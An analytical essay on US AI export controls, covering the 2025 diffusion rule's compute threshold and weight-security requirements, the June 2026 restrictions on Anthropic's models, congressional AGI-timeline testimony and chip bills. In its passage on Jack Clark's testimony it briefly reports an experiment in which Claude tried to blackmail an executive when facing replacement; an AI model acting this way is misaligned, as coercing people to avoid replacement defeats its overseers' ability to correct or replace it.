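A real training run supports the 40% assumption fairly well. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 31 million H100-hours, which works out to 35% of peak speed. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach the threshold.

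No public model had reached 10^26 operations in January 2025, so the new category affected none of them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. Grok 3, released in February 2025, probably passed it. xAI trained the model on a cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in a month. Leading developers now keep most of their training figures private, but their best models are almost certainly well beyond the threshold.

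### Open weights and a rising threshold

BIS exempted every model with published weights. This partly followed an existing rule, since the EAR already excluded most published information from their scope. BIS also argued that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed the risks, which left it free to revise that judgement later. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) later described the benefits in more detail, arguing that open weights lower costs through competition, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and let many organisations build on advanced models.

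The exemption also covered future models. BIS wrote in its security guidelines that they did not prevent a company from deliberately publishing weights, so a company required to keep a covered model's weights under guard could still post them online for anyone to download.

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, called the difference in treatment a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance". The imbalance is especially hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will help amateurs make weapons, since an amateur can get an open model much more easily than a stolen one. The exemption makes most sense if the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models and if BIS could reconsider before open models caught up.

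The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release that the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26 operations, and the law firm Gibson Dunn expected it to raise that threshold by amending the rule. The effective threshold would also have risen automatically as published models improved, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would steal a closed model when a more powerful one was free.

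If matching the best open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even if its developer's secret methods had made it better than the open one. The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough model.

This provision would probably have narrowed the control over time, because 4E091 would have covered fewer closed models as open models caught up with the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as rapidly closing that gap.

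A rising threshold partly conflicts with the capability-risk argument, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen does not become safer when a stronger model comes out. In its public guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the danger as the spread of the most advanced models "at any given time", which is closer to an argument for keeping a lead. Its point about theft partly reconciles the two arguments, because once a dangerous ability is free to download, protecting another model that has it from theft achieves very little.

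### How companies had to guard the weights

Approved data-centre firms and companies using the exception had until 15 January 2026 to meet three sets of security standards. The baseline was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. AGORA's copy of the rule also bans windows in the server areas of approved data centres and requires either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

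The second set dealt with theft over a network. Companies had to store covered weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through every interface that touched the weights. If an interface was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, it could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte model, that speed is:

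2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

That is slower than most home internet connections, so nearly any useful interface would have needed the stricter treatment. The six-month limit would make sense if officials expected stolen weights to go out of date quickly, but it may just have been a convenient cut-off.

The third set concerned staff. Companies had to vet everyone with access and watch for insider threats. No one who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country was to have unescorted access to the data centre. Precautions like these are aimed much more at foreign spies than at amateurs.

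### Is a threshold above every existing model a forecast?

BIS could have chosen 10^26 without making any new prediction about AI. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had already required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the government. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By January 2025 the largest models had reached about half of it, so reusing the number also spared companies from applying for licences for products they were already selling.

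Even so, a control that covers no existing models is pointless unless some are expected to reach the threshold. The allowances for approved national firms rise eightfold, doubling every eight months, which gives a rough idea of the growth BIS expected. If training compute grew at the same rate from half the threshold in January, it would reach 10^26 operations in about September 2025, four months after exporters had to start complying. Whoever set the threshold presumably expected the first covered models within a year or so.

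That prediction was safe because the chips were already in place. Predicting what such models could do was harder. Jones Day (2025), another law firm, said the next generation of models was "identified as posing an extreme national security risk". No public model of that size existed in January 2025, so this claim could only be an extrapolation from smaller ones. BIS had been more cautious in the preamble.

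The threshold therefore implies a forecast that larger models would arrive soon, but not that AGI would. It is set as an amount of computation rather than a capability. If nobody had been going to train a model with 10^26 operations until 2040, there would have been little reason to adopt the weight control in January 2025. But the larger models did not have to be transformative to justify the control, because a chatbot somewhat better than its predecessors at troubleshooting a chemical weapon would have been reason enough.

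### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

BIS determined that training compute was a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the preamble as quoted by Gibson Dunn. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Compute is also practical to regulate because officials can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of a run, before the model is finished and without testing it for dangerous abilities. A threshold as high as 10^26 operations does not affect small companies and universities, since the 70 million H100-hours needed to reach it would cost about $140 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour.

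*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents compute thresholds as one way to identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny. BIS relied more heavily on its threshold of 10^26 operations. Crossing it triggered a licence requirement unless an open model was already as good.

The main weakness of the proxy is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. A common estimate of training compute is:

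operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens of training data

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released less than three weeks before the diffusion rule, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 still performed about as well as Llama on many benchmarks.

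BIS expected to raise its threshold, but a threshold meant to catch a given ability should fall over time if that ability needs less compute every year.

Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it try many answers and pick the best. OpenAI's o3, whose December 2024 results had impressed Gregory Allen of CSIS, gained much of its strength this way. Someone with stolen weights could do the same, and those operations would not count under the control list entry.

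A small specialised model can be dangerous too. BIS's example, a model trained on chemical or biological data, might need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's 2023 order had allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS set no such lower threshold for 4E091.

Defenders of the proxy can partly answer the first two objections. Running a model for longer takes chips, which the rest of the diffusion rule limited. A more efficient training method also helps the developer with the most chips build an even stronger model. The largest training runs are therefore a fairly good sign of who is ahead, but a much worse guide to when a model first becomes dangerous, which was the question BIS raised in the preamble.

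### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS never enforced the weight control. But thirteen months after BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without counting operations.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. That evening the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, it did so to avoid the difficulty of complying customer by customer.

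The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained it. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), relaying the Reuters report, says Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The main concern was cyber misuse. RUSI adds that the government and Anthropic disagreed about a perceived flaw that might let users bypass the models' safeguards.

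In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said the action appeared to be "a significant new application" of export control powers to advanced AI. Commerce eased the restriction eight days later. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, and Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff.

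On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. He credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks (Asokan, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, 2026). He explained that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

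Lutnick's reason concerned an ability that two finished models already had, so it would have been just as strong if AI had stopped improving on 12 June. BIS's reason in 2025 concerned models that nobody had yet released. The difference also affects how a control can end. Anthropic could satisfy Commerce by improving its safeguards, but the 2025 rule was based on the number of operations that went into a model, which safeguards don't change. A developer could escape that rule only if BIS raised the threshold, open models caught up, or the developer published the weights itself.

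Enforcing 4E091 would not have addressed Lutnick's concern. In 2025 BIS wanted to keep the weights in secure hands, but it let foreign customers keep using the models online. The 2026 letter restricted that use, and at first it also shut out the foreign employees whom BIS had deliberately exempted.

The two measures also went through different processes. Gibson Dunn described the diffusion rule as the product of broad interagency work. In July 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Yet according to RUSI, the justification for the letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies", the phrase used in section 1758 of ECRA, which has its own interagency process. The letter is therefore good evidence of what worried Commerce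 that week, but weaker evidence of a government-wide view.

Ten days before the letter, the White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government an early look at "covered models". The new threshold for these models is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is based on training operations or on what a model can do.

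## What did Congress hear about AGI timelines?

Congress heard several forecasts of transformative AI at its hearings on chips and China, and the two most specific came from Anthropic employees. The officials who ran the export controls talked about China's military, surveillance and their own budgets. Members of Congress began to speak openly of AGI and superintelligence in June 2025, but they usually returned to older arguments when they discussed chips.

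### What the officials said

Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2023, four months after the first controls. According to the House transcript, he named China's military-civil fusion strategy and its "stated intentions for global dominance in artificial intelligence" as threats. He said that many of the powerful chips in consumer goods could also run mass surveillance in Xinjiang or help model nuclear missiles, and he denied that the United States was waging economic warfare. His opening statement did not say what AI might be able to do in future.

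The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, was more interested in whether restricted technology was getting through the controls. He pointed out that in the first quarter of 2022 BIS had refused only 8 percent of licence applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List, and had approved more than $23 billion worth. Estevez could answer that complaint without a view on AGI. WTTL's *Estevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload* reports that he asked for money at a later hearing, saying BIS had more to do "in an era of strategic competition".

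Thea Kendler, his assistant secretary, gave a fuller account two months after the October 2023 rules. In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II*, Kendler (2023) told a House subcommittee that China was developing advanced AI in the hope of surpassing the American military, and that this "demanded a clear, strategic export controls response". She listed much the same uses of AI as the 2022 preamble. She also quoted a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress had created, on the advantage of a machine that can "perceive, evaluate, and act more quickly and accurately than a human". This was the closest she came to discussing AGI, but the comparison concerns speed and accuracy, and she gave no year for it.

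Kendler told the subcommittee that the October 2023 updates did not represent new "policy objectives". BIS had just introduced frontier models as a concern in the preamble to the chip rule, but she did not mention them when she explained the rule to Congress. She described performance density, foreign subsidiaries and the longer list of chipmaking tools. As evidence that the controls were working, she cited Chinese chip manufacturing. China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, had made no major advance beyond 90 nanometres, she said, and the country's largest chip foundry had removed its 14-nanometre process from its website. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing covered by MeriTalk, she again said the controls were meant to thwart China's military modernisation.

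Jeffrey Kessler has headed BIS since March 2025. Two of his hearings before the House Foreign Affairs Committee had "AI arms race" in their titles, but he has said little about AI itself. In June 2025, he defended a $303 million budget request as a way to protect national security, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). He warned the same day that "China is catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He was discussing AI chip production by the Chinese company Huawei, which he expected to make just 200,000 chips that year.

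In July 2026, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, described his bureau's mission as guarding "the crown jewels of the American economy". He wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and discussed fines, tariffs and Chinese software in cars. His prepared statement mentions AI only in the hearing's title, although Commerce had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models a month earlier. Members did ask about chips. Legis1 reports that the hearing produced the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China.

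The White House budget office clears agencies' testimony before officials deliver it, so a prepared statement is no better a guide to their private beliefs than a preamble is. Officials are also unlikely to predict superintelligence in a budget request. Their answers to members' questions are less controlled, but in these exchanges members mostly asked about licences, smuggling and staffing.

### The hearing of June 2025

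The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates competition with China but cannot send bills to the House floor. On 25 June 2025, it heard from three outside witnesses on AI, who disagreed about how much anyone could predict.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the clearest date. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) said that "powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" he meant a major advance on existing systems, which he described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asked Congress to strengthen the chip controls and restrict exports of certain model weights. Six weeks earlier, BIS had announced that it would drop the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

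Anthropic had a commercial interest in this advice because it competes with Chinese developers, who would have fewer chips, and needs many chips itself. Clark told the committee that for two and a half years every leading AI company had underestimated how much compute it would need.

He made bolder claims in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. In the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he says that extremely powerful systems will be built in "the coming 18 months or so" and that Anthropic expects "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. He was answering a question about whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, and he returned to the date when members asked about state laws and safety tests. When they asked about chips, he gave no date, but said that the competition depended on compute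 and that selling it to China would give China the tools to harm American interests.

One can still build a timeline argument for the controls from Clark's testimony. He said China was "multiple years" from matching the best foreign chip factories and lithography machines. If powerful AI was 18 months away and China needed several years to make comparable chips, the controls would hold China back throughout the period that mattered most. Clark came close to making this argument in his written addendum, where he credited the controls with limiting China's chip production "during a critical window in AI development".

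His other main argument is about capability risk. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to DeepSeek's latest model, which refused four. Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13 of them. He also described an experiment in which Claude sometimes tried to blackmail an executive when it faced replacement, and said that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China. These risks would support some restriction on China's chips even if powerful AI were due in 2040, so Clark's statement passes the first two tests for a timeline argument but the third only in part.

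The forecast looks fairly accurate as of December 2026, with a little time left before its deadline. AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics and programming, "a country of geniuses" is no longer a strange description. His spoken version looks less accurate, because AI has not yet changed the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution.

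Mark Beall was the witness most concerned with superintelligence. He had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies Congress to prepare for very advanced AI. Beall argued that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was towards artificial superintelligence, and he called this race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it.

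Beall said that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, though he relayed a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come sooner than anyone was prepared for. He called superintelligence "theoretical" for now but predicted it within "the next several years", a forecast too vague to have been confirmed or refuted by December 2026. He asked for the Chip Security Act, which would make exported chips easier to trace, and for limits on China's use of American chips through the cloud. He also wanted the government to test AI systems for loss of control and to hold narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

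Beall's chip proposals fit the first of his races much better than the second. His main evidence was smuggling, and he cited an estimate that about 100,000 advanced chips, worth $2 billion, had reached China in 2024. Keeping those chips out would slow Chinese developers but would do nothing about an American laboratory that lost control of its own system. His point about timing applies to both races. He said that export controls always work with a lag and that Washington had taken a long time to enforce the 2022 controls, so it had to act well before it needed the results.

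Helen Toner of Georgetown University had described such a lag to another group of lawmakers in May. She said DeepSeek had trained its model on American chips bought in 2023, before BIS tightened the limits, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, wrote that it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict" how AI would develop or when people would adopt it (Mahnken 2025). He expected a contest lasting years and decades. Yet he told members that export controls were "extremely important", though not sufficient, since China would improve over time. He thought controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because the materials and know-how were well defined and few people had them. Mahnken and Clark both supported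 export controls, but they disagreed about whether anyone could predict how AI would develop.

### Members of Congress and superintelligence

Several members went further than any of the officials. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate it. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI would "soon" be able to do its own research and development, and asked where the red line was. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an account of the hearing in the newsletter Transformer, said such awareness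 would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

No member gave a year for AGI's arrival. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, mentioned 2030, but as China's target date for leading the world in AI. The talk of superintelligence also had surprisingly little effect on what members said about chips. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to agree that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips. His reason was that Chinese companies used them to modernise China's armed forces and facilitate human rights abuses. He was also planning an AGI bill, but it would require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that bind people. The chairman, John Moolenaar, defended the Chip Security Act by citing smuggling and DeepSeek.

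Republicans on the committees that oversee export controls and intelligence spoke mainly of a race. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for BIS, said the bureau was critical to winning the "AI arms race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing* (2025). In November he wanted to close loopholes to stop China's military modernisation and its "pursuit of technological dominance", according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees credited the controls with strengthening America's advantage. They asked Congress to secure that lead in a joint statement, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement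 on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026).

### The witnesses of late 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 the practical question was whether to let China buy better chips, above all Nvidia's H200. At a House hearing on chipmaking tools on 20 November, McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, called controls on those tools the most decisive leverage the United States had, and tied them to leadership in AI and to military modernisation. On 2 December, three witnesses before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee each gave a different reason for keeping the best chips from China.

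Tarun Chhabra, who helped explain the first chip restrictions in 2022 as a White House official, now led national security work at Anthropic. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by 20 January 2029, and that AI could transform science and manufacturing "in just years, not decades". He asked the government to refuse exports of H200-class chips by any company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* noted that he had served in the Biden administration, which he now criticised for acting too slowly to preserve America's lead.

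Chhabra linked the policy to the pace of AI more directly than Clark had. He wrote that if progress continued on its current trajectory, relaxing the controls would come to look like as great a strategic folly as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. This implies that selling the chips would do less harm if progress stalled. But he also repeated Sullivan's lead argument of 2022, which doesn't depend on a forecast, and asked for "as large of a lead as possible". He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many. Together, those figures imply a roughly 400-fold advantage in new computing power. His forecast has two years left and looks well on track.

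Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had inferred short timelines from the diffusion rule, cited a longer one in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025). He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that AI might have all human cognitive abilities in "the next five to 10 years", or between 2030 and 2035. Hassabis has since shortened that to two or three years from October 2026. Allen used the quotation to explain companies' spending plans rather than to justify the controls. Five companies planned to spend more than $450 billion in 2026, more than the whole Apollo programme cost after adjusting for inflation.

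He based his case for those controls on what they had already done. Without them, he thought, the first data centre with a million AI chips might well have been built in China. He was also unusually candid about their drawbacks, saying they had made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to do without American technology. One Chinese memory maker had put more than 800 people to work on replacing it before any significant control applied to the firm. But he argued that wanting to replace American tools didn't mean China could do it, and that China had also come to dominate solar cells, where there were no controls.

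James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises on China, made a purely military case in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Mulvenon, 2025). He said open sources showed the Chinese armed forces designing American technology into their systems because it performed better and used less power. He was answering industry leaders who claimed that China's military did not need American chips. His argument was the same one made in 2022 about present military use, supported by newer evidence.

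On 14 January 2026, a day after the administration issued its new H200 rules, Matt Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that selling the chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation. Pottinger was a former Trump official, now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank. He and Anthropic's chief executive had forecast Nobel-level AI by 2027, but he left that date out of his testimony, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), and said only that "transformational capabilities are beginning to emerge". He listed about a dozen military uses of the chips and warned that subsidised Chinese firms would take market share from American ones.

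Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy in the Biden White House, testified at the same hearing. Finer (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, recalled that the controls had aimed at "maintaining and in some areas increasing" the American advantage. He said they had come "not a moment too soon", given how fast AI was advancing. He made that judgement in hindsight, and did not say what officials had expected in 2022. The economist Oren Cass, of the conservative group American Compass, argued from the administration's own documents. He opened with a passage on denying adversaries computing power for economic and military reasons, then said he had copied it from Trump's AI plan.

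The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that witnesses and lawmakers attacked the sales while the White House's top technology adviser defended them in testimony.

Later witnesses focused on the race with China. In April, Alperovitch, speaking for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said he expected AI to transform every industry and battlefield (*China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes him comparing chip sales to selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race. In June, Feith, a former Trump official now at the Hudson Institute, presented export controls to the Senate Banking Committee as a way to preserve technological, economic and security advantages (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

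The strongest objections to tight controls came from companies that sell chips or rent them out. In May 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, told the Senate Commerce Committee that American technology had to be widely available abroad. Smith argued that whichever country's AI the world adopted first would be hard to displace. He too was arguing for an American lead, but he measured it by customers, while Chhabra and Pottinger measured it by computing power.

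### The reasons in the bills

The main chip bills would restrict exports in different ways. Their sponsors justified them by citing smuggling, military use, American customers' needs or the national lead. None of the reasons in this table refers to AGI or superintelligence.

| Bill | What it would do | Main reason | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require controlled chips to contain a means of verifying their location | Detect smuggling, so that partners can buy more freely | Introduced in May 2025 |
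| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern | American companies were waiting for chips | In the Senate's defence bill of October 2025; negotiators dropped it in December |
| SAFE Chips Act | Make Commerce refuse licences for chips better than China could already buy, for 30 months | Keep the technological edge | Introduced in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales | Keep chips from military use | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
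| MATCH Act | Ban sales of the most essential chipmaking tools to China | Stop China from building its own advanced chip industry | Same committee approved it in April 2026 |

Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). In the bill's statement of Congress's views, the drafters said that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world, and that tracking chips could allow looser controls on friendly countries. The GAIN AI Act had a more domestic purpose, and its policy statement would have had Commerce refuse licences for the most powerful chips and hold back other advanced ones while American customers were still waiting for them. A chip shortage is a good reason to put American customers first, whether or not they are building AGI.

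Senator Pete Ricketts announced the SAFE Chips Act around the time of the December hearing, according to Quiver's *Ricketts Leads Senate Hearing on AI Leadership and Challenges from Communist China*. The bill's 30-month ban would have constrained the president for most of his remaining term. That is a simpler explanation for its length than a hidden AGI timeline, since the bill was written while he was considering H200 sales. The length is still the bill's most suggestive sign of such a timeline, because a ban counted from the bill's introduction would have lasted until mid-2028, within the period in which Chhabra expected powerful AI.

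The AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, had the most determined outside support. In June 2026 a coalition asked Congress to put it in the annual defence bill. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) warned that smuggling, cloud access and China's own chip production would "erase an advantage built over years". The signatories could agree on that whether or not they expected superintelligence, and a bill needs votes from members who have never thought about AGI and from some who dismiss the idea. That may be why campaigners and sponsors preferred this kind of argument.

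A House committee passed the MATCH Act and several other bills on 22 April. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* lists a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling and another on the theft of AI models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

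## Why did the Trump administration rescind the diffusion rule?

In May 2025 BIS said it was dropping the diffusion rule mainly because the rule would have burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Neither reason depends on when AGI arrives. Two weeks earlier Anthropic had urged BIS to keep the rule because powerful AI might exist by 2027, but BIS did not address that forecast in its announcement. Over the following months the administration described winning at AI as having the rest of the world run on American chips, models and cloud services.

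### The objections

Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, began attacking the rule before BIS had published it. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), by Oracle's executive vice president, warned that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. In January, his *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) said the draft would also shrink the world market for American chip firms by 80 percent. That figure is hard to believe, since the United States and its closest partners would have kept almost unrestricted access to the chips.

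His better argument was that most chips are used for ordinary work. Banks use them to catch fraud, hospitals to improve care and software companies to run sales tools, often in data centres that American cloud companies own and monitor. The few sites able to train a frontier model draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars", so he wanted BIS to regulate only those. This would have covered a giant data centre in the Gulf, but it would have done much less about a shell company that buys servers in one country and ships them to another.

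Glueck was one of the rule's angriest opponents, but he agreed with its drafters that training the largest models was a special case. He said the United States must control the use of AI chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction or frontier models that could lead to AGI. He gave no date for AGI.

After BIS issued the rule, Glueck (2025) argued in *America Last?* that it shrank 143 countries to three and a half. He got this figure by dividing 25%, the share of its computing power that an approved American cloud company could put in the middle tier, by 7%, the limit for any one country. But the result is a minimum. A company using its whole allowance would need at least four countries, and could put 1% in each of 25. His complaint that the rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen was better founded.

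Nvidia also had a lot to lose. Fortune (2025) reported that it earned more abroad than in the United States, and that 17% of its revenue came from China. The China figure matters less here because the older controls already barred Nvidia's best chips from China. The new rule threatened its sales everywhere else. In its public statement, Nvidia called the restricted products "mainstream" computing and accused the government of trying to rig the market.

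The trade associations complained about procedure as well as cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule rushed, and the National Foreign Trade Council thought BIS had bypassed normal rulemaking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Sullivan replied that agencies had worked on the rule for eight months and considered companies' views throughout.

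Foreign governments objected mainly to the tiers. The European Parliament (2025) listed 17 EU members in the middle tier, and some members of the Parliament argued that this would divide the single market. A German company could buy freely while an Austrian competitor faced limits. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by PISM in Warsaw, warned that the limits could hold back Poland's plans to digitalise by 2035. Just Security reported that Israel was also unhappy.

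By April, Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker had signed a letter urging Lutnick to withdraw the rule and offer an alternative before companies had to comply on 15 May (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Ricketts wanted to stop China from "capturing the world market" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing on 8 May that global sales would be a critical measure of success in the AI race (TechTarget, *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*).

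### Anthropic's case for keeping the rule

Anthropic took the other side in a letter to BIS dated 29 April, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The company expected powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, works on its own for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. Elsewhere it gave a range of 18 to 36 months, or late October 2026 to late April 2028.

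Anthropic's argument started from China's difficulty in getting compute. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 1.04 trillion operations a second per watt, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fivefold each year at American laboratories and threefold at Chinese ones. If both rates held, the gap would grow by a factor of 5/3 a year, or about 2.8 in two years. The company wrote that the first country to build powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that controls would therefore achieve most if the government applied them immediately.

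BIS had written in the rule only that improvements "may continue". Anthropic named a capability and a date, so its case passes two of the three tests for a timeline argument and partly passes the third. Without the date, the case would lose its claim about a decisive advantage in 2027 and much of its reason to act this year rather than next. Its arguments about smuggling, and about data centres moving abroad as solar panel and battery production had done, would be unaffected.

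The smuggling evidence is uneven. Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips, the kind of case that worried BIS. Another example involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at roughly $40 million, or $23,500 each, so the cheaper chips were not the hardware that trains frontier models.

Anthropic wanted BIS to tighten the rule by lowering the 1,700-chip exemption for small orders. But it also suggested letting countries with good security move up a tier, which could have addressed some of the diplomatic objections without abandoning the rule.

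Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, as it did when it later testified to Congress. It told BIS that a shortage of chips was holding American laboratories back, and limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for Anthropic. Unlike Nvidia, it has no chip sales abroad to lose. This doesn't make its forecast wrong, and Anthropic had been making similar forecasts elsewhere, but a company in its position would probably have favoured the rule even if its timelines had been longer.

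Anthropic's request not to pause the rule conflicts directly with Glueck's request. He had written in February that there was "no AI crisis that can't wait 90 days", but by Anthropic's estimate, 90 days was between a twelfth and a sixth of the time left.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

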